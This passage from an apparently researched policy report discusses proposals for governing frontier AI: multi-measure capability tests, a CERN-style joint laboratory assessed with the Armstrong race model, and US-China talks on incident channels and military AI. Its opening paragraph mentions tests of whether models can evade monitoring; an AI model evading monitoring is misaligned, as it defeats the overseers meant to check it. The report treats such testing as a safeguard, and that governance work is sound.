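Kaplan would combine tests of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Companies would find it harder to game several measures than one, but they would also have more to dispute, especially if a model passes some tests and fails others.

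### A CERN for AI

Some proposals would have states do AI research together. They often cite CERN, which twelve European governments agreed to build near Geneva in the 1950s. Its members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and its convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled an American particle collider after spending about $2 billion, and the United States later contributed $531 million to CERN's collider. The knowledge such a machine produces is a best-shot good, and producing it had become too expensive for even the richest country alone, so it made sense for countries to pool their money.

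Frontier AI is already well funded. American private investment in AI in 2025 was nearly 200 times CERN's annual budget. But companies underfund safety research that protects other people, and a joint laboratory for that research would fit the theory of public goods much better than one for building frontier AI. It could pool money, computing power, researchers and access to companies' models, and publish the methods that do not make AI more capable.

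A joint laboratory that built frontier models might only add a competitor. The Armstrong race model gives a rough estimate of the effect. With five equal teams, moderate enmity (0.5) and no information about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If governments set up a sixth team and the others carry on, it rises to 67 per cent. If two of the five merge into the laboratory, leaving four teams, it falls to 50 per cent. Merging all five ends the race and the danger it creates. The model assumes that the laboratory is no more capable than its rivals. A laboratory with a long lead could take more care, but it would need an enormous budget.

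To end the race, governments would have to close or absorb every other frontier project, which would take inspections and penalties like those in the draft treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy, an international authority that would own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the plan failed. The United States and China could have the same argument about who hands over its models first. Scher and colleagues put a jointly monitored project at the end of their plan, as one possible condition for lifting the halt.

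If a joint frontier AI laboratory published everything, as CERN does, it would give dangerous abilities to anyone who wanted them. So its models would be club goods, available only to its members. Countries left out would have good reason to start their own projects, and whoever controlled the laboratory would have no rival.

### Talks between the United States and China

All the broader designs need the United States and China to take part, but their talks are still far from that point. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November, according to their announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

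The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff a warning channel or what would follow a warning. A government may also hesitate to report an incident, because doing so would reveal what its models can do and might bring new restrictions, much as South Africa's report of Omicron brought travel bans.

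Limits on AI are further off. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, called advanced chips the "crown jewels of American technology" and said their sale was not part of the September talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. Both Trump and Xi have resisted calls to slow AI development.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in China in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement, so neither side has a text against which to check the other.

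Greer compared the incident channel to communications between the Kremlin and the White House during the Cold War. The two governments set up their hotline in 1963. They first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972 and did not agree to let each other's inspectors into missile bases until 1987.
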